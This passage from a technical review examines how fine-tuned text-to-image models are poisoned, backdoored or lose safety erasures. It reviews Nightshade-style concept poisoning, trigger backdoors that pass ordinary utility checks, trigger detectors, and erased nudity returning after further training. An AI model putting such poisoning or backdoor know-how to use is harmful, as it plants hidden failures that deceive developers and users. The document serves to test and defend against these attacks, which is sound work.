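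The same-seed distances are hard to interpret. French horns changed most, with a distance of 0.27 when they were the target and at most 0.072 otherwise, yet their accuracy fell by only 2 points. For tench the distance was 0.036 and accuracy fell by 87 points. (The paper's summary gives a range of 0.005 to 0.085, which leaves out the French horn result.)

#### The spillover calculation

The largest off-target loss was for cassette players, whose accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.29 in the model aimed at chain saws. If the two sets of 100 images were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

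$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{100} + \frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{100}} \approx 0.067$$

The loss of 0.13 is then about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96. With 90 off-target comparisons, four or five would pass that cutoff by chance without any spillover, so one result of this size is unremarkable.

In fact, none of the 90 passes. The unpaired standard error is probably too large, as one would expect when both models use the same seeds. A paired test needs the number of images that changed in each direction, and the published accuracies give only the difference between those numbers, 13. Two of the possibilities are:

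| Only the base model right | Only the tuned model right | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.02 |

Correcting for 90 comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.0006. The top row would be good evidence of spillover and the bottom row would not.

Cassette players also lost accuracy in eight of the nine models aimed at something else. All nine comparisons use the same 100 base images, so a base set that happened to score high could produce this pattern. Gas pumps, by contrast, gained accuracy in seven of the nine. The unpaired 95% interval for the cassette players runs from a loss of 26 points to about zero, so the data neither show spillover nor rule it out. With 1,000 images from each model, the standard error would be about 2 points.

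### How poisoning spreads to related concepts

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) built Nightshade, a tool artists can use to deter companies from training on their work without permission. It can alter a picture of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, but a model trained on the picture learns features of something else, such as a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the model generates cats when prompted for dogs.

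The team poisoned single concepts in SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, and checked about 2,000 others. The table groups those concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in CLIP's text encoder. The team treats concepts less than 4.8 apart as related. Each percentage is the share of images that CLIP assigned to the wrong concept. That share was below 8% for unpoisoned models.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
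|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Beyond a distance of 9, the poisoned models did as well on average as clean ones. More poisoned images widened the damage, mostly among concepts at distances of 6 to 9. Many more concepts fall in that range than closer in, so with 300 poisoned images and equal testing of every concept, that range would account for more wrong pictures than all 18 closer neighbours together. A tester who tried only synonyms such as "puppy" and "hound" would miss most of the affected concepts.

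These figures may understate the harm, because CLIP can recognise a badly drawn object. Shan and colleagues show a picture of a six-legged dog that counted as correct. When the model was trained on 50 poisoned images, people considered only 20% of the "correct" pictures of the poisoned concept usable.

Text distance also misses some associations. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model failed on the prompt "a painting by Michael Whelan", which names a well-known fantasy artist but doesn't mention fantasy. Van Gogh's style was unaffected. In a larger test with 195 artists and four models, poisoning a style with 200 images spoiled 91% to 96% of the pictures prompted by an artist's name alone. This is another reason to test familiar associations as well as near neighbours.

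### Poisoning many concepts at once

Shan and colleagues then poisoned up to 500 concepts in the same SDXL model, with 100 images for each, and scored it on 20,000 COCO captions:

| Concepts poisoned | CLIP similarity to the prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Once 500 concepts had been poisoned, the model's output was close to noise even for unpoisoned prompts such as "a person". Noise had a better FID here than the working anime-tuned model described earlier, so the fall in CLIP similarity is clearer evidence of the collapse.

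*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several members of the team, added a neutral fine-tuning control. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 50,000 image-caption pairs, including 40 plainly mismatched pairs for each poisoned concept. They tested 1,000 concepts, half of which were never candidates for poisoning. In the table, "match" is the share of images above a CLIP similarity threshold that about 90% of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5's images pass. "Usable" images must also pass a threshold for visual appeal.

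| Concepts poisoned | SD 1.5: match | SD 1.5: usable | SD 2.1: match | SD 2.1: usable | SDXL: match | SDXL: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 90.0% | 88.4% | 91.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 65.4% | 57.6% | 85.4% | 18.1% | 56.4% | 49.5% |
| 250 | 43.3% | 41.6% | 81.4% | 17.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% |
| 500 | 35.7% | 35.6% | 71.5% | 11.6% | 47.3% | 38.4% |

The control models did well, so ordinary fine-tuning on this much data doesn't explain the losses. Unpoisoned concepts degraded about as much as poisoned ones. Poisoning 100 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with disguised images like Nightshade's left unpoisoned concepts with a lower match (71.7%) than poisoned ones (81.0%).

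The Stable Diffusion 2.1 results also show that a tester who used the CLIP threshold as the only utility check could have approved a damaged model. With 100 concepts poisoned, 85.4% of images still passed the threshold, although Ding and colleagues found that many were just a single block of colour.

#### Why the model collapses

Ding and colleagues measure how hard a training set is to learn with a score they call alignment difficulty. For an image *x* with caption *y*, among *N* training pairs, it is

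$$\mathrm{AD}(x,y) = 0.8\,D(x,y) + 0.2\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y,y_k)\big|$$

The first term is the mismatch between an image and its own caption. The second is large when similar images have dissimilar captions, or similar captions have dissimilar images. The team proves that poisoning more concepts can raise the difficulty of the whole set. They conjecture that beyond some point the model can no longer learn all the conflicting pairs and instead produces a blend of them that doesn't look like any particular thing.

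The measurements only partly fit this. With mismatched images, difficulty rose from 0.441 to 0.592 as the damage grew. But something besides this score must affect the damage, because poisoning 500 concepts with disguised images left fewer pictures matching (56.6%) than poisoning 100 concepts with mismatched images (65.4%), despite a slightly lower difficulty (0.465 versus 0.470).

*Awakening the Hydra* (2026), a later paper, attributes the same collapse partly to overlap between the image regions that the altered concepts occupy in cross-attention. The paper's method is meant to plant many hidden changes while keeping ordinary images intact. If such methods work, a model could get a good general score and still contain a large number of poisoned concepts.

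### Later training and newer models

Further training on clean data repairs some of the damage. Ding and colleagues took a collapsed Stable Diffusion 1.5 model and trained it on 30,000 clean pairs. The share of images that matched their prompts rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, still far below the control's 90%, and most of the gain came from the first 10,000 pairs. They recommend going back to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning.

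The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 can also learn a poisoned association. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, trained it to draw Donald Trump for prompts containing "joker", and the association faded as they continued training with a clean human-preference reward. That later training used a variety of "joker" prompts, so it may work less well for a developer who doesn't know which word is poisoned. Duan and colleagues also planted associations through the preference data, with success rates of up to 96.9% on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, so preference training can't be relied on to clean a model. The "joker" experiment tracked the planted association and doesn't show how far damage spreads to other concepts.

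### What keeps the damage local

Poisoning a single concept can also damage a model's images of other concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on a few mismatched images captioned "a photo of a cat", with no clean images. The unwanted content also appeared in pictures of dogs, trucks and airplanes. It was strongest for subjects whose pictures from the base model most resembled its pictures of cats. On 2,000 COCO captions, FID rose from 40.4 to 46.8 after training on five images and to 160.3 after training on 50.

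| Experiment | Concepts targeted | Limit on the change | Effect on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beerens and Higham, SD 2 | 1 | Cap on weight change | Average accuracy loss of 0.4 points |
| Shan and colleagues, SDXL | 1 | Mostly clean training data | None visible on average |
| Wu and colleagues, SD 2 | 1 | None | FID up by 6 to 120 |
| Ding and colleagues, SD 1.5 | 100 to 500 | Mostly clean training data | Matches down by about 24 to 56 points |

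In the single-target experiments, damage seems to stay closer to the target when a cap on the weight change or plenty of clean data keeps the model near its starting point. None of the experiments isolates the effect of the size of the weight change. Beerens and Higham tried only one cap, and under it accuracy on the target fell by 87 points for tench and 2 for French horn. They suggest that resistant classes might need a larger change, with some loss of image quality. Wu and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so their 50-image model also had ten times as many training steps as their five-image model. The extra steps may have moved the weights further, but the paper doesn't report how far.

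The effect of the number of targets is clearer, though the amount of poison rose with it. In Ding and colleagues' main experiments, 100 poisoned concepts made up 8% of the training data and 500 made up 40%. In a smaller test on ImageNet classes, poisoning 10 of the 100 classes used in fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the others only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.4%. Poisoning all 100 cut accuracy on the remaining ImageNet classes to 19.0%, but it also meant that every training pair was mislabelled. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR10's ten classes didn't follow this pattern. Their accuracy on clean classes was 62.0% with two classes poisoned and 87.4% with eight.

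A fairer test would keep the total number of poisoned images the same and divide them among one, ten or a hundred concepts. It would also record how far the weights moved in each model and in a neutral control. If models whose weights had moved equally far did worse on unrelated prompts when the poison was spread over more concepts, that spread would be the likely cause.

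## Side effects that a passed utility check can miss

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 prompts through a tuned model, checks every image and finds no failures. The model may still fail on some prompts. If it fails on a share *p* of them, the chance of seeing no failures among *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

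For 10,000 prompts this gives about 0.03%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than 3 prompts in 10,000. A service that handles a million similar prompts a day could still produce 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If a detector catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to almost 0.04%.

The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one ordinary prompt in 10 million. A test with 10,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million prompts. The overall failure rate on ordinary prompts is tiny, but a person who knows the phrase can cause a failure every time.

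Some other side effects arise only when someone trains the model again after the check. Others are already visible in the images, but no standard score measures them.

### Planted behaviour and ordinary scores

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared published backdoor attacks on diffusion models. Five of its tests made Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat instead of a dog when the prompt contained a trigger. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judged the images. The last column compares each tampered model's images with the clean model's, using ordinary prompts and the same starting noise. The measure is LPIPS, which scores the visible difference between two images and is 0 when they are identical.

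| Attack | Trigger works | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | FID | LPIPS from clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 83.4% | 19.3 | 0.175 |
| PaaS (TI version) | 88.7% | 84.3% | 18.4 | 0.006 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 83.0% | 17.7 | 0.178 |
| PaaS (DB version) | 51.3% | 70.9% | 38.3 | 0.588 |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.9% | 18.0 | 0.213 |

The benchmark gives no accuracy or FID for the clean model, so the exact loss on ordinary prompts is unknown. But LPIPS directly compares a backdoored model's images with the clean model's, and it is almost zero for the TI version of PaaS. That model's pictures for ordinary prompts were nearly identical to the clean model's, yet its trigger worked 88.7% of the time. A utility check on ordinary prompts could not have flagged it, however many prompts the tester used.

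The DB version of the same attack would probably have failed an ordinary check, because its accuracy was 12 to 13 points below the others'. Its trigger was also less reliable. A large change in ordinary images is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but a small one is not evidence that the model is clean. The three LPIPS values near 0.2 are hard to interpret without a neutral fine-tuning control.

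All five attacks worked less often on Stable Diffusion 2.0, although three triggers still succeeded more than half the time.

*BackdoorDM* also tested defenses against the triggers. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms cut the trigger's success by 49 points for the TI version of PaaS but raised it by 43 points for BadT2I. T2IShield, which is designed to locate the trigger and weaken its effect inside the model, reduced every trigger's success to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts to zero for all five models. Either the repair destroyed the models or something went wrong in the test. A repaired model therefore needs a new utility check, since measuring only the trigger's success would have revealed neither problem.

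### How well trigger detection works

Two detectors from 2026 judge one prompt at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, use only prompts and images, so a customer without access to the model's weights can apply their method:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists the objects in the image.
2. The program notes any object that is missing from the image and any that the prompt did not mention.
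3. It deletes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt and generates five images from the changed versions.
4. If the same mismatch keeps appearing, it flags the prompt.

For example, a prompt about a dog with an umbrella might produce a cat, an umbrella and a tree. When the prompt changes, the tree is likely to disappear, but the cat will keep appearing if a trigger caused it.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method caught 95.4% of prompts with a trigger and wrongly flagged 15.1% of those without one. A simple CLIP comparison of prompt and image caught 71.9% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. Without steps 3 and 4, the method's false alarm rate rose to 93.1%.

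The results for single attacks are less certain. The paper describes 200 test prompts per attack, half of them with a trigger, but one published false-alarm rate, 10.34%, matches 3 out of 29 and can't come from 100 harmless prompts. The paper also says that false alarms for object replacement are below 5%, but its table shows rates of up to 14.3%.

Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, a far higher share than a real service would receive. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would flag about 1,600 harmless prompts for each triggered prompt it detected.

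Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, examine the model's cross-attention layers instead. Their detector, SET, multiplies the match scores *S* between image locations and words by a factor *λ* before the layer turns them into weights:

$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

Here *V* contains the values for the words, *R* is the layer's output, and *λ* = 1 gives the normal output. SET measures how far the output moves at five values of *λ* between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps. It learns the usual pattern of movement from 1,000 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose movement doesn't fit that pattern.

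Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET classified 84.8% of prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It scored above 96% on three attacks but only about 65% on the other two. One of these uses sentence structure as its trigger, so there is no odd word to notice. On that attack, SET would still rate a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one 92.9% of the time, so its scores separated the two kinds of prompt well, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. A tester who has no examples of triggered prompts has no obvious way to choose a better cutoff.

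SET needs access to the model's internals, and it uses the cross-attention layers of a U-Net, but FLUX.1 has no U-Net. More importantly, neither detector can find a trigger that is missing from the test prompts. Both may be more useful as filters on a live service, where an attacker eventually has to submit the trigger.

### Erased concepts that return

A developer may erase nudity from a model, confirm that the erasure works and that ordinary scores have held up, and release the model to users, one of whom then trains it on cartoons. Kim, Choi and colleagues tested this case in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three sets of anime-style pictures that they checked by hand for exposed body parts. The table shows how often the models drew exposed body parts for prompts that asked for or hinted at nudity.

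| Model | Before further training | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, separate adapters | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

The first row is a control, a model without any erasure. Training it on the same pictures slightly reduced nudity, so the pictures did not teach it to draw nudity. In the second and third rows, further training must have undone part of the erasure. The Danbooru pictures did the most damage, probably because the team chose pictures close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

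Further training also partly restored an erased style. Erasure lowered the CLIP similarity between images and the titles of famous Van Gogh paintings from 0.313 to 0.173. Further training raised it to between 0.207 and 0.253, recovering about 25% to 57% of the drop.

The team saw a related effect in a newer model, FLUX.1 [dev]. Before further training, 3% of its images contained an artist's signature, even though the prompts mentioned one. After 2,000 training steps on Pokémon pictures without signatures, 25% did. The team believes the training reactivated something FLUX's developers had suppressed. FLUX's training details aren't public, so nobody outside the company can confirm this.

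#### What the further training had learned

A tester can subtract a LoRA adapter (the added weights) from a model as well as add it. When Kim, Choi and colleagues subtracted the Pokémon adapter from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the resulting model generated less nudity, even when prompted for it. This suggests that the adapter had learned to reverse the erasure along with the cartoon style. They show a few example images but give no count.

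Their remedy, which follows from this result, is to remove the erasure adapter, train the new style on the original model, and then put the adapter back. The last row of the table shows how well this works. However, it requires the developer to supply the erasure as a separate part, which a user can then leave off.

Nudity often returned in the first few hundred training steps, before the model had learned the cartoon style. A tester who repeats the safety test after further training should therefore include an early checkpoint as well as the final one.

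#### Edits judged by people

He et al. used human raters to test whether a safety edit lasts. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE, trained it further on anime pictures, and generated images from 50 unsafe prompts. "Blocked" images are those that the model's built-in filter replaced with a black square.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
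| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then DoRA (a variant of LoRA) | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

After LoRA, the model was as unsafe as before the edit. Ten prompts had started producing unsafe images and one had stopped, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.01. The full fine-tuning result is less clear. The number of unsafe images rose by six, but the filter also stopped blocking seven images, so some of the increase may be images the filter had hidden. A safety test should turn the filter off or count blocked images separately.

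On FLUX.1 [schnell], where the filter blocked nothing, the edit reduced unsafe images from 11 to 3 out of 50, and further training raised them to 7. That increase could easily be due to chance.

### SPQR and the size of the loss

*SPQR* covers more methods than the other two studies. It takes models, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, that 11 erasure methods have made safer, and trains each one further on harmless material. The material includes 5,000 COCO pairs, COCO captions translated into four languages, artwork and medical scans. Two automatic detectors then measure harmful output on sets of unsafe prompts. On 250 images that people had also labelled, the detectors missed 11% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones.

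The benchmark combines four scores for safety, prompt-following, image quality and robustness. It defines robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the rise in the percentage of harmful output after further training. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means that the model became less safe. The table shows results for six of the methods. The first three result columns are for full fine-tuning on COCO, and the last is an average over Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi captions.

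| Method | CLIPScore change | FID change | Robustness, full | Robustness, LoRA | Robustness, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.000 | −1.4 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 |
| UCE | +0.005 | −11.3 | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| ESD | +0.016 | −4.9 | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 |
| STEREO | +0.026 | −14.8 | 0.383 | 0.923 | 0.340 |
| AdvUnlearn | +0.026 | −57.4 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 |
| FMN | +0.030 | −63.7 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.259 |

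For all 11 methods, CLIPScore stayed level or rose and FID improved. A developer who repeated only the utility check after further training would have concluded that the model had improved, even when its safety had declined.

The size of the decline is much less certain. By the formula, AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 corresponds to a rise in harmful output of only 1.7 percentage points, although the paper describes a severe collapse. The published scores also can't all come from the formula. Before further training, SalUn produced harmful output only 0.2% of the time, so it had almost no room to improve, and its score under the formula could be no higher than 0.55. The paper reports scores of 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA.

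SPQR's reported 57-point fall in AdvUnlearn's FID is also odd, because three other teams measured the score at about 20 and FID can't go below zero. SPQR may have used fewer images or a more damaged copy of the model. Its ranking of the methods may still be informative, but developers shouldn't use these scores to estimate how much harmful output will return.

Robustness was lower with translated captions than with English ones for nine of the 11 methods. ESD showed the same pattern on FLUX, scoring 0.682 with English captions and 0.315 with translated ones. These tests measure safety after training in another language, so they don't show whether a tuned model generates worse images from Arabic or Hindi prompts.

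*SPQR* found that LoRA usually preserved safety better than full fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with the safety losses that Kim, Choi and colleagues measured. Their results suggest that the effect of LoRA training depends on how the concept was originally erased. It left the share of unsafe images at about 9% when they had erased nudity with full fine-tuning, but raised it from 3.9% to 20.0% when they had used a LoRA adapter for the erasure.

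Repeating the original erasure after further training recovered 86% of the earlier safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. This result is preliminary and covers three methods. The repeated erasure could also cause new damage, so the utility check has to be run after it.

### Shifts in who appears in the images

A model can have excellent quality and prompt-matching scores even if it draws every "CEO" as a man. He and colleagues also checked whether their edit to counter gender stereotypes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, described earlier, persisted after further training. They used CLIP to classify the gender of each person.

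| Profession | Original | Edited | Then full fine-tuning | Then LoRA | Then DoRA | Then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Housekeeper | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Farmer | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Lawyer | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Hairdresser | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
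| Average | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The paper defines these figures as distances from an even split, but such a distance can't exceed 0.5. They are almost certainly shares of one gender, probably the one stereotypically associated with the job, so 0.5 means balance.

The average in the DoRA column is 0.55, the same as the edited model's, but the value for housekeepers rose from 0.58 to 0.74 and the value for hairdressers fell from 0.63 to 0.43. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the edit had survived intact.

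These shifts may be due to chance, though. The paper describes 30 images per profession, and with so few, two samples from the same balanced model would typically differ by about 0.13 (one standard error). The largest change, for teachers after LoRA, is about 2.4 standard errors. If nothing had changed, there would still be roughly a 30% chance that at least one of the 24 comparisons would show a shift that large. With 200 images per profession from each model, the standard error would fall to about 0.05, low enough to detect a shift of 0.15 fairly reliably.

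Testers can also use the same images to compute the per-prompt Vendi score, a measure of diversity, because a model may keep an even gender split while generating the same two faces every time.

### Extra checks and their limits

A person or a vision-language model with access to the training data can find captions that plainly don't match their pictures, but a person will miss disguised images such as Nightshade's. Inspecting data also doesn't help against attacks that use no training data, such as EvilEdit, which *BackdoorDM* includes.

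A tester can also subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's to see which layers changed. If the developer reports training only the U-Net and the text encoder has changed too, the tester has good reason to ask why. But the size and location of a change don't show how it affects the model's output.

| Check | What it can reveal | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-seed image comparison | Unexpected changes on ordinary prompts | Very little if both sets of images already exist | Triggers that the prompts don't contain |
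| Inspection of training data and weights | Mismatched captions, or changes to layers that should be untouched | Access to the data and both models, plus hours of reading | Disguised images, and what a weight change does |
| Trigger detector | Triggered prompts among those submitted | 1,000 harmless prompts and access to internals for SET; five extra images per prompt for BlackMirror | Triggers nobody has submitted; many false alarms when triggers are rare |
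| Safety test after further fine-tuning | Return of erased content | At least one extra training run and a second safety test | Other training data, methods and lengths |
| Demographic counts | Shifts in who appears for a given job | About 200 images per job from each model | Traits the classifier doesn't record, and its own errors |

Which side effect to check first depends on who trained the model and what happens to it next. A developer who erases a concept and then publishes the weights should prioritize testing safety after further fine-tuning, since users will almost certainly train the model again. The test should include both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with a copy of the base model trained the same way as a control. Someone who downloads a tuned model from a stranger has more reason to worry about triggers, and repeating the fine-tuning on a trusted base model may be safer than relying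 on the detectors.
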